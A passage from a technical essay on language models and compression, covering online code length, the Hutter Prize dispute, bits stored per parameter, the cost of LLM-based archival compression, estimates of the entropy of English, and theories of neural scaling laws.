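In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this cost as a measure of the model's complexity. They call it the regret, and define it as the data's online code length minus its code length under the final trained model. For example, the counting model from the first section, which predicts As and Bs, encodes AAAAAAA in three bits. Its final counts give A a probability of 8/9. Encoding all seven letters with that probability would take 1.2 bits, so the regret is 1.8 bits.

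Yang and colleagues prove a link between an online code's regret and the size of the model, even though every bit of the code encodes data. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is at least the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, in a code based on the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. In their experiments on two sets of small photographs, the regret also had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the network did on new images than on its training images.

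*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and the loss at which it levels off. This area stays modest if learning follows a power law. If the loss above that level falls as n^(−0.37) with the amount of text n, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, its average over the file is 1/(1 − 0.37), or about 1.6, times its value at the end. An online compressor therefore compresses a long file somewhat less well than its final model would. Storing the weights instead can take many times more space than the file itself.

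Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the two approaches on the task of sending the label of every image in a dataset to someone who already has the images. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 photographs in ten classes.

| Method | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| No model, all labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
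| Weights sent as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights sent after pruning and rounding | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights sent only as precisely as necessary (variational code) | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Online code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending the weights of an ordinary network takes far more bits than sending the labels with no model. The online code is the shortest on both datasets, and its networks classify 99.5% and 93.3% of new images correctly. A network with millions of parameters can therefore give a short description of its data, as long as the parameters themselves don't have to be sent.

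Training a model during compression avoids storing its weights but takes more computation. In *NNCP v2*, Bellard (2021) trained a transformer with 187 million parameters on enwik9 while compressing the file to 112 MB. Storing the weights at two bytes each would have taken 374 MB. To learn as much as possible from each symbol, the program trains on segments of 192 symbols that overlap almost entirely, so each symbol passes through the network about 192 times. It also retrains on the last 10 million symbols after every 500,000 new ones, which adds the equivalent of 20 more passes. The program processes 1.94 kB per second, compared with 17,400 kB per second for gzip. Compressing the file takes about six days, and decompressing it takes about as long. Bellard guarantees correct decompression only on exactly the same hardware and software versions.

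Hutter suggests a less demanding schedule for converting an ordinary network to online use. The compressor retrains the network only when the amount of decoded text has doubled, so training takes about twice as much work in total as training once on the whole file. The compressor codes each stretch of text with a more out-of-date model, which makes the code somewhat longer.

### How much can one parameter hold?

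Mahoney's rule of thumb for sizing a network is that the information capacity of its parameters, on the order of 1 bit each, should match the compressed size of the training data. Mahoney gave the rule on the Hutter Prize mailing list, replying to a request for comments from ram, who ran the Pythia experiment in the last section (*Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression*, 2025). ram then asked for a paper that formalises the idea, but nobody in the thread answered. The rule is best treated as a conjecture with two parts, one about the capacity of each parameter and one about matching total capacity to the data.

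Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of transformers in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained the models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another, so any compression must come from memorising. As they added sequences, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. They took that plateau as the model's capacity, which averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in 16-bit precision and 3.83 in 32-bit precision. Doubling the bits per weight therefore raised capacity by only 9%. The true capacity may be higher, since training doesn't necessarily find the best weights.

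| Study | What the model memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, all weights trained | random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan, Du and Feng, small adapters | random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | synthetic facts | about 2 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |

The adapters in the table are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) found that the adapter figures still rose by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time, so they are slightly low. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the result by Allen-Zhu and Li. The figure nearest to Mahoney's is from Song and Ye (2026, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*). Their models learned a single random label for each four-token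 input, which may fill a network less efficiently than predicting every token of a sequence. The first part of the rule is right to within a factor of about four, and most measurements are above 1 bit.

The second part, about matching, works fairly well in compression contests. Gains from enlarging tufazip levelled off at about 77 million parameters on enwik8 and somewhere around 190 million on enwik9. The best programs compress these files to about 15 MB and 105 MB, so the gains levelled off at roughly 1.6 and 4.4 bits of compressed text per parameter.

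Developers do not usually match a language model's capacity to the size of its training data. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, with four bytes per token and about 0.65 bits per byte, a model is trained on some 52 bits of compressed text for each parameter. Morris and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to nearly 5,000 bits per parameter. They also found that matching capacity to data is a bad choice for predicting new text. In their experiments on web text, loss on unseen passages got worse as the training data approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model with no room left to memorise individual passages has to learn patterns that many passages share.

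These measurements also show why counting the model's size discourages memorising. Stored weights usually take 16 bits each and can hold about 4 bits of arbitrary text, so an entrant who memorised the test file would add about four bits to the model for each bit saved on the text. Rounding the weights more coarsely would narrow the gap, but a model cannot hold more bits than the file that stores it. Adding a weight therefore reduces the total size only if it helps to predict many different passages.

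### The dispute over the Hutter Prize

Hutter defends counting the decompressor's size as the only rule that cannot be cheated. Without it, a 1 GB "decompressor" that printed enwik9 would win with an empty archive. The usual alternative in machine learning is to test on text that the model has not trained on, but he says this can fail in several ways. Much online text exists in many copies, so test passages can end up in the training data by accident. Entrants can tune their programs to the test score or hide the test text inside them. Even a secret test set may have leaked, and a huge network may already have read all of Wikipedia. None of this matters when the decompressor's size counts, because any answers stored in it add to the total.

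He concedes that counting the model's size excludes many of the best networks, although he suspects that some of their lead comes from the leaks he describes. As a remedy, he suggests training online or using a larger body of text. He also defends the limits on computing resources, which he thinks keep the prize from going to whoever can spend the most.

Gwern accepts that counting the model's size is sound in theory but argues that it has made the contest irrelevant. Modern models improve by growing very large and training on vast amounts of text, and a contest to compress a 1 GB file excludes such models almost by definition. He sees almost no sign that the prize has influenced mainstream AI research in 20 years. He also points out that the shortest program is of little use if it takes absurdly long to run.

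Gwern's proposed contest would drop the penalty for model size and instead test models on text written after they were submitted. Entrants would submit frozen models, and the organisers would run them, perhaps monthly, on a fixed budget of computing power. They would score each model on how well it predicted new edits to Wikipedia, after some filtering of vandalism. They would also give every entrant the current champion's predictions for each token. An entrant could match the champion by copying these predictions, and would score only for the information it added. Gwern thinks this would let newcomers build on the champion's training instead of paying to repeat it.

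Testing on text written after the deadline, as Gwern proposes, rules out memorising as reliably as counting the model's size does, and needs far less text to test a large model. But Gwern's scheme doesn't limit training compute, so a rich laboratory would have an advantage that the champion's predictions only partly offset. Results from different months would also be hard to compare, whereas enwik9 has been the same file since 2006. *Uncheatable Eval* already scores models on recent text without counting their size, and freezing the entries first would remove its remaining risk of leaks.

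The size of the file matters more here than whether the model's size is counted. By the formula at the start of this section, 100 TB of text would justify a model with more than 100 billion parameters, although this is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit had 36 billion. Hutter's larger body of text would therefore answer most of Gwern's objection in principle, but Delétang and colleagues judged even terabytes of test data infeasible on reasonable hardware. Online training on 1 GB only partly answers the objection, since tufazip stopped improving at a few hundred million parameters. Gwern's proposal is more workable for measuring today's large models, but counting the model's size remains the better rule for a public file that entrants have had years to study.

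### When would language-model compression save money?

Outside contests, the receiver may already have the model, and the main cost is then running it. *Waiting to Decompress* (Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the saving in storage would take 10 years to cover the cost of compression, compared with storing the text uncompressed, and 120 years compared with using a conventional compressor.

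Their estimate assumes Amazon's cloud prices:

- storage costs $240 per tebibyte (TiB, about 1.1 TB) per year
- a machine with an Nvidia L40S GPU costs $0.804 per hour, on a three-year reservation
- a one-core machine for conventional compressors costs $0.019 per hour
- the models, which have at most 8 billion parameters, take up no storage, because everyone already has them

The tests used 100 MiB of Wikipedia text and 100 MiB of Python code. Kipf and colleagues raised the models' speed from 2.58 to 57.52 KiB per second by splitting the text into chunks, processing many chunks at once and reusing earlier calculations. They chose a context of 128 tokens. A context of 1,024 tokens improved the compression factor only from 7.77 to 8.01 and more than halved the speed. Even the cheapest usable language model cost over 100 times as much to run as the most expensive conventional setting.

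At 57.52 KiB per second, compressing one TiB takes about 5,200 hours and costs roughly $4,200. A compression factor of 7.77 lowers the storage bill from $240 to $31 a year, so the saving would take about 20 years to cover the cost. The published figure of 10 years presumably assumes a faster run. The 120-year figure is easier to reproduce. If a conventional compressor shrinks the text 3.7-fold, between the results of gzip and xz on enwik9, the language model saves only a further $34 a year and takes about 120 years to cover its cost.

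Both periods are probably too short for rarely read archives, the data Kipf and colleagues have in mind. Their price chart shows archival storage at no more than about $0.005 per GiB per month, or $61 per TiB per year. At a quarter of the storage price, the saving takes four times as long to cover the same computing bill. The estimate also leaves out decompression, and reading the archive once would roughly double the bill.

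Kipf and colleagues extrapolated five years of GPU and storage prices five more years ahead. GPU prices per operation have fallen quickly, especially in the last two years of their data, while archival storage prices have fallen much more slowly. If both trends continue, they expect language-model compression to become economically viable within about a decade. The direction is plausible, since almost all of the cost is computing. But computing would have to become about 12 times cheaper to cut 120 years to 10 at constant storage prices, and about 48 times cheaper at archival prices. Fine-tuning a model on the archive would improve compression, but the additional weights would count toward the compressed size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kipf and colleagues estimate 7 to 35 million additional parameters, or 14 to 70 MB at two bytes each, which is negligible for a terabyte but large for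 a 100 MB file.

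## How low can the loss go?

No language model could predict every word, however large it was or however much compute it used. A news story contains names, figures and phrasing that the earlier text doesn't determine, so the loss on new text has a floor above zero. Suppose an author tosses a fair coin once every 100 characters to choose between "big" and "large". Recording each toss takes one bit, and more compute can't reduce that, so the floor is at least 0.01 bits per character.

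Some texts have a much lower minimum loss than others. In 2006 Mahoney measured how well ppmd compressed successive parts of enwik9. The compressed size fell from 22% of the original to about 8% for roughly 150 MB in the middle, which contains thousands of articles on American towns, apparently generated from census tables.

The floor also falls as the predictor sees more of the text. Shannon calculated this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) from tables of letter frequencies, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. A predictor that treats all 27 characters as equally likely needs 4.75 bits per character. Knowing how common each character is lowers the floor to 4.03 bits, also seeing the previous character lowers it to 3.32, and seeing the previous two lowers it to about 3.1.

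The lowest loss a predictor can reach also depends on the information it already has. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". Without the key, the file looks like random noise and takes 8 bits per byte to encode, but a short program that contains the key can print the whole file. On a smaller scale, a model trained on text about a company can encode its founder's name in fewer bits than one that was not. The paper also gives Kolmogorov's proof that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every file, so nobody can be sure how far a predictor's average loss is above the true entropy.

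### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon used a person as the predictor, because anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about its statistics. He took 100 short samples from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject guessed each next character until told the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Given the previous 100 letters, the subject's first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

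The guess counts contain the same information as the text. An identical twin of the subject, who makes the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the text from the counts alone. But the counts don't show how confident the subject was, so they give only a range for the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time, the second 10% and the third 10%. Two quite different situations would produce these figures:

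- The odds are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at every character. The entropy is then 0.92 bits.
- The next character is certain 70% of the time, and the rest of the time three characters are equally likely. The entropy is then 0.3 × log2 3, or 0.48 bits.

Shannon proved that these are the extremes for an ideal predictor. His real counts at 100 letters of context gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. He concluded that the entropy of ordinary literary English is about one bit per letter, and thought it might be even lower with context spanning paragraphs and chapters.

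Shannon's estimates had a large sampling error. As the context grew from five letters to seven, his upper bound rose from 2.2 bits to 2.8 and then fell to 1.8, although extra context cannot raise the true entropy. He also noted that people generally did worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits, with 70 characters of context. To estimate the value for unlimited context, they fitted three formulas, which gave 1.39, 1.35 and 1.57 bits. The 1.57 estimate can't be right, because it is above the measured bound of 1.41.

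Their final estimate of 1.22 bits uses only the 1,000 best sessions. Choosing the best sessions probably favours easy sentences and lucky guesses as well as skilled players, so the estimate may be too low. They also found that small samples tend to give low estimates, because rare surprises don't turn up in them. Shannon's estimate of 1.3 bits came from 100 samples and could be too low for the same reason.

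### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, removed the ambiguity about confidence by asking people to bet. A player divides her money among the 27 symbols, and the part on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1. If she divides the money according to the probabilities she believes, a starting dollar grows after n symbols to S = 27^n times the probability she gave to the whole text. Solving for the number of bits per symbol gives

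estimate = (1 − (1/n)·log27 S) × log2 27

The formula's estimate is the player's log loss. A player who always spreads her money evenly finishes with one dollar, which gives an estimate of 4.75 bits. A player who achieves 1.3 bits over 75 characters finishes with about 10^78 dollars.

According to Ren and colleagues, the twelve players who bet on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian* scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character. Two others, who bet on 220 characters of a psychology book, scored 1.26 and 1.30. Combining a group's bets gave 1.25. The method is very slow, and when Ren's team tried it online, most people gave up.

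Mahoney thinks that betting overstates the entropy, because people tend to overrate unlikely events, as buyers of lottery tickets do. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he tried to narrow Shannon's range another way. He had computer models whose entropy he already knew play the guessing game, and checked where the known value fell between Shannon's two bounds. The results suggested 1.1 bits or less for English.

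Computer models also give upper bounds on the entropy of English, and these have fallen as the models improved. In 1992, Brown and colleagues reached 1.75 bits per character with a model that predicted each word from the two before it. Ren and colleagues note that by 2019 a transformer had reached 1.08 bits on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols, which is lower than their own estimate from human players.

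### Entropy, human performance and the fitted constant

The entropy of English, the human level of prediction and the constant in a fitted scaling curve are different quantities, though writers on scaling often treat them as the same. The entropy is a property of the source. Human performance is the loss of one kind of predictor, so on average it can't be below the entropy. The fitted constant is extrapolated from the losses of one family of models, with one kind of training data and usually one context length. As an estimate of the entropy, it can be too high, because better data or a longer context would lower it, or too low, because the formula is wrong. For Mahoney's encrypted zeros, a curve fitted to any number of ordinary compressors would be flat at 8 bits per byte, though the file contains almost no information.

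The constant in the original Chinchilla formula, 1.69 nats per token, equals 0.61 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. The corrected constant, 1.82, equals 0.66. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that tokens from four recent models averaged 4.65 to 4.79 characters on ordinary web pages. At that length, the original constant would be about 0.51 to 0.52 bits per character.

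Gwern has put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and other writers have repeated the figure as the human baseline. Lukas Finnveden could not find the number in the essay Gwern linked to, which gave Shannon's range and a series of higher estimates. Gwern replied that 0.7 was a judgement based on Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, an extrapolated value of 0.8 and upper bounds of about 1.3. He rounded down because he thinks such studies underestimate people, who get little practice at the task.

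The physicist Peter Grassberger arrived at 0.8 in *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* (2002) by measuring 1.82 bits per character on books from Project Gutenberg and then extrapolating to infinitely long text. The figures behind 0.7 therefore include a lower bound and a long extrapolation. No player in these experiments scored close to 0.7.

After the Chinchilla paper appeared, Finnveden asked how its loss could never fall below 1.69 if people reached 0.7. Gwern answered that the 0.7 is per character and the 1.69 is per token, so at about three characters per token the human figure would be 2.1. But that 2.1 is in bits, while the Chinchilla constant is in nats. Converted to nats, the human figure is 1.46 per token at three characters per token and 1.94 at four. It is above the original Chinchilla constant of 1.69 only if tokens average more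 than about 3.5 characters.

| Figure | What it is | Bits per character or byte |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 100 letters of context | range for the entropy | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, combined bets | human performance | 1.25 |
| Gwern | judgement of human performance | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, news from July 2026 | measured loss | 0.64 |
| Chinchilla formula, original and corrected | fitted constant | 0.61 and 0.66 |
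| Tan and colleagues, 80 open models | fitted constant | 0.43 |

The experiments with people used text without punctuation or capitals, which Mahoney estimates add about 0.25 bits per character. The language model had to predict punctuation and capitals too, yet its loss was about half the best human score. The texts were different and the human samples were tiny, but a gap this wide suggests that mid-sized models already predict ordinary prose better than people do. Human performance is therefore a poor guide to where the loss will stop falling.

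### Two floors for the same data

A fitted floor is uncertain even when the measurements are good. Take two invented curves for loss in nats per token, where C is compute in arbitrary units:

- Curve A: 1.8 + 0.6·C^(−0.18)
- Curve B: 1.6 + 0.795·C^(−0.12)

| Compute | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.400 | 2.395 |
| 10 | 2.196 | 2.203 |
| 100 | 2.062 | 2.057 |
| 10,000 | 1.914 | 1.863 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.850 | 1.751 |
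| no limit | 1.800 | 1.600 |

From 1 to 100 units of compute, the curves never differ by more than 0.007 nats, or 0.3%, which is less than the Farseer law's average error on larger training runs. A researcher with data from this range could not tell which curve was right. Curve B has a lower floor but a smaller exponent, and the effects of these two differences on the loss nearly cancel until compute goes well beyond the measured range. Curve A needs a million units to reach a loss of 1.85, while curve B needs about 15,000.

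A wider range of compute narrows the choice, but fits to real training runs have the same problem. The two fits to Meta's runs gave very different floors.

### Does the entropy itself keep falling?

Fitting a constant floor assumes that the loss approaches a fixed level. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg questioned this. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011), he replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic axes, saw that about a dozen points lay close to a straight line, and conjectured that the total entropy of n characters of text grows roughly as √n. A text 100 times longer would then contain only ten times as much information. The entropy per character would fall towards zero, so a reader far enough into a long text could predict each next character almost perfectly.

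Dębowski (2018), in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, calls that consequence dubious and describes a weaker form of the conjecture:

H(n) = B·n^β + h·n

H(n) is the total entropy of n characters, h is the entropy per character that remains however long the context is, and β is between 0 and 1. The entropy of the next character is then about h + βB·n^(β−1), which falls towards h as a power of the context length. Hilberg's original version has h = 0 and β = 1/2.

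One can test for the power law without knowing the floor, h, because it cancels out of the information that two neighbouring blocks of n characters share. That information is 2H(n) − H(2n), which equals (2 − 2^β)·B·n^β under the formula. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts this with sources that have a fixed number of unknown parameters, such as a coin of unknown bias, where the shared information grows only as the logarithm of n. A text could produce the faster growth by repeatedly referring to a very large store of facts. *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) connects this explanation with the conjecture. Each passage would then help to predict later ones, and there would always be more facts to learn.

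Dębowski cites an experiment with conventional compressors on 13 collections of press text, up to 8 GB and in five languages, which put β at no more than 0.884. At that value, ten times as much context removes 23% of the part of the loss above h, compared with 68% at Hilberg's value of 1/2. The result is suggestive, but an upper limit on β can't confirm the conjecture, which requires β to be above zero.

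Dębowski also measured the longest passage that occurs twice in a text of n characters. Its length grows in proportion to log n for simple random sources, but roughly as the cube of log n in German, English and French. Going from a thousand characters to a million would double it in a simple source and multiply it by about eight in a real language. He proved that growth this fast forces the conditional Rényi entropy per character to fall to zero. This measure gives more weight to the most predictable passages than ordinary entropy does, so ordinary entropy may still stay above zero.

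Language models allow tests with much longer contexts. Scheibner and colleagues measured the loss of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, at each position in long documents. On web pages, the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though much more slowly than Shannon's short contexts would suggest. On poems, the loss per character was higher and seemed to level off. As the context lengthened, the models became almost certain of a growing share of tokens, which accounted for about half of the decline in their uncertainty. In a model that the team trained, predictions from short contexts approached their final quality early, while predictions from long contexts were still improving late in training. Some training compute therefore goes into learning to use distant text.

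The results are consistent with an entropy that falls to zero, but they don't establish it. The decline may come from the reader gradually working out a document's topic and style, in which case it would stop once these were clear. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which a reader becomes steadily more certain of the grammar behind the text. It reports that this theory agrees with Scheibner's measurements at long context. Ren and colleagues could not rule out zero entropy with human players either.

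### Estimates from recent language models

Loss still varies widely between types of text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 925 stories from Reddit, which is 0.92 bits per character at four characters per token. They also proposed a theory of why the loss is this high. The theory treats a text as divided at random into at most four parts, each of those into at most four more, and so on down to single words. The entropy of this process is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured loss. The match may be a coincidence, because the theory counts the ways of dividing a text and leaves out the choice of words.

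The largest open models reach a much lower loss on excerpts from the Pile, a mixture that includes program code. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, cite 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3. Both figures are upper bounds on the entropy of that mixture.

Badger and Neligeorge propose a way to estimate entropy with less compute. An ordinary language model has to determine which tokens are predictable while also predicting them. Their method adds a second network that reads the whole passage in advance, including the tokens still to come, and passes a short summary to the predictor. The size of the summary counts towards the total, so storing the text in it can't make the estimate falsely low. A summary of 64 numbers of 8 bits each for 1,024 tokens adds 0.5 bits, or 0.347 nats, per token.

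| Tokens of training text | Ordinary model | New model, before summary | New model, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1 billion | 2.612 | 2.502 | 2.849 |
| 32.8 billion | 2.549 | 2.297 | 2.644 |

The table gives the loss in nats per token on passages that fill the whole context. The new model improves about three times as much from the extra training text, but it is still behind when the summary is counted. Badger and Neligeorge expect it to overtake the ordinary model after about 46 billion tokens. Even so, 2.644 nats is about 0.97 bits per byte with their tokenizer. That is far above what the largest ordinary models achieve, though the text is different from the Pile. The method is also still unproven at the scale of those models.

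## Why would loss follow a power law?

Classical learning theory gives power laws for models with a fixed number of parameters, but loss on language falls more slowly than those laws predict. A theory therefore has to explain the slow rate as well as the shape of the curve. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the leading hypothesis is that the exponent reflects the statistical structure of the data. Text contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and once a model has learned the common ones, it can improve only as it sees the rare ones.

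### Memorising rare items

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked this out for the simplest learner he could think of. Each example is an item with a label, such as a word and its category. The learner stores every pair it sees and makes an error only when it meets an item for the first time. If item i has probability θ_i, the chance that it comes next and was absent from the first n examples is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. The expected error is the sum over all items:

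error = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Now rank the items from most to least common, and suppose that their probabilities fall with rank as i^(−(α+1)). Word frequencies follow a law of roughly this kind, known as Zipf's law. The error then follows in four steps:

1. The factor (1 − θ_i)^n is close to 0 for items much more common than 1/n and close to 1 for items much rarer than 1/n. The learner has therefore probably met the first group and missed the second.
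2. Setting i^(−(α+1)) equal to 1/n puts the boundary between the groups at a rank proportional to n^(1/(1+α)).
3. The total probability of all items beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α).
4. Putting the boundary rank into r^(−α) gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

For example, let the item at rank i have probability 1/(i(i+1)), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. At high ranks they fall as i^(−2), so α is 1 and the exponent is 1/2. After 100 examples, the boundary is at rank 9, because 1/(9 × 10) is above 1/100 and 1/(10 × 11) is below it. The items beyond rank 9 have a total probability of 1/10, so the error is about 10%. After 10,000 examples, the boundary is at rank 99 and the error is about 1%. Hutter's more exact calculation, which has no sharp boundary, gives an error of 0.886·n^(−1/2), or 8.9% after 100 examples and 0.89% after 10,000.

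Rare items matter more when α is smaller. With α = 0.1, the error is about 1.177·n^(−0.091), which is 77% after 100 examples and 51% after 10,000. Using ten times as much data cuts the error by 19%, the same as for Baidu's character-predicting networks.

The shape of the curve depends on the distribution. If m items are equally likely, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) draws the same distinction for learning in general, with exponential curves in uniform environments and power laws in environments with many rare situations. If probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error of Hutter's learner falls as 1/n, which is also too steep for language.

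Hutter also measured a learning curve on the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of files for testing compressors. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well, but the error eventually fell faster than the power law because the text has a limited number of different words and the learner had already seen most of them.

The learner never generalises from one item to a similar one, and the theory does not cover model size. Hutter calls the theory "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but believes it captures a true reason why error scales with data. When he added noise to the labels, the loss kept its original power law but gained a floor and a term that falls as 1/n.

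### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to skills and pieces of knowledge, which it calls quanta. It assumes that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequency of the k-th quantum falls as k^(−(α+1)). By step 3 above, a network that has learned the first n quanta has excess loss proportional to n^(−α).

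If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model size N and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If the network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum, n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) with the amount of data D, and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is Hutter's result. The constant α therefore determines both exponents, and the data exponent is the smaller.

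Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker for the subtask. The network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits, a different set for each subtask, was odd or even. The loss on any one subtask stayed flat, then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, so the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. However, the measured exponent for training steps was 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29. Rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

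The evidence from real language models is weaker. Across the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on many quanta. This explanation is hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

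They also looked for individual quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to their gradients, the changes to the weights that would improve each prediction. Many groups shared a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, because loss fell with model size as N^(−0.083). The method is imprecise, since it gave a slope of −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4.

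The predicted slope is uncertain too. Michaud and colleagues fitted the loss without a floor and left out the largest model because it did not fit the line. When Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the Pythia losses with a floor in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the exponent nearly doubled, which would move the predicted slope to roughly −1.15.

The relation between the two exponents is easier to test. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a size exponent of 0.348, so the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.26. The fitted value is 0.37. Michaud and colleagues noted that the original Chinchilla exponents were somewhat closer to their prediction than to equality, but the corrected exponents are almost equal. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes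 a "Domino" model, in which the network learns skills one after another and the exponents for size and steps are the same.

### Dividing up a surface

Geometric theories treat the network as an approximation to a smooth function. An input may consist of thousands of numbers, but the features that matter for the prediction may vary in only d independent ways. The inputs then lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a larger network divides this manifold into smaller regions and fits a flat piece to the function in each one:

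1. With N regions in d dimensions, each region is about N^(−1/d) wide.
2. A flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to the square of the width, N^(−2/d).
3. For small errors, the excess log loss is proportional to the square of the miss, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

If d is 4, a network with 16 times the parameters has regions half as wide and one sixteenth of the excess loss. If d is 40, the same improvement takes about a trillion (2^40) times the parameters.

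Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the trained networks' internal activity, and it was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. The formula also worked for a simple image classifier. For language, Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but the measured value in the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 was above 90. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only a minimum exponent. The exponent can be larger when the function being learned has a simple structure, which makes it easier to approximate.

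The gap is much wider if the fit includes a floor. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 implies a d of 11 or 12, about an eighth of the measured value, so the minimum is of little use for predicting the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan also measured a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that no single number describes the geometry of text.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. As the number of training examples D grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent is also proportional to 1/d. They call this resolution-limited scaling. When a network of fixed size has far more data than it needs, the remaining error comes from chance variation in the training sample and falls as 1/D, whatever the data or the architecture. They call this variance-limited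 scaling.

Their experiments on images showed both types of scaling. In the resolution-limited type, changing the image set or adding noise strongly changed the exponent, but merging the categories into broader ones did not. This fits the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs, though it was unclear whether the exponent matched the measured dimensions on standard image datasets. Language poses a further problem because text is a sequence of discrete tokens, and Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious manifold in such data.

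### Does the exponent come from the data or the network?

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. They assume that more training text helps a model mainly by letting it use tokens further back. Tokens far apart are only weakly correlated, and chance variation hides weak correlations in a small sample.

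On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−0.88). The sampling noise in a text of P tokens falls as P^(−0.5). Context is usable only out to the distance where the correlation drops below this noise, so ten times the text makes the usable context about 3.7 times longer. The lowest possible excess loss falls with context length as n^(−0.325), so the longer context reduces it by 35%. Excess loss should therefore fall with the amount of text as a power law with exponent 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the same calculation gives 0.141.

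Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers on both collections, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range. This is a stricter test than the earlier theories passed, because the calculation has no constants fitted to the learning curves. But the figure for context length comes from trained language models, and the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Whether the theory holds for models with trillions of training tokens is an open question.

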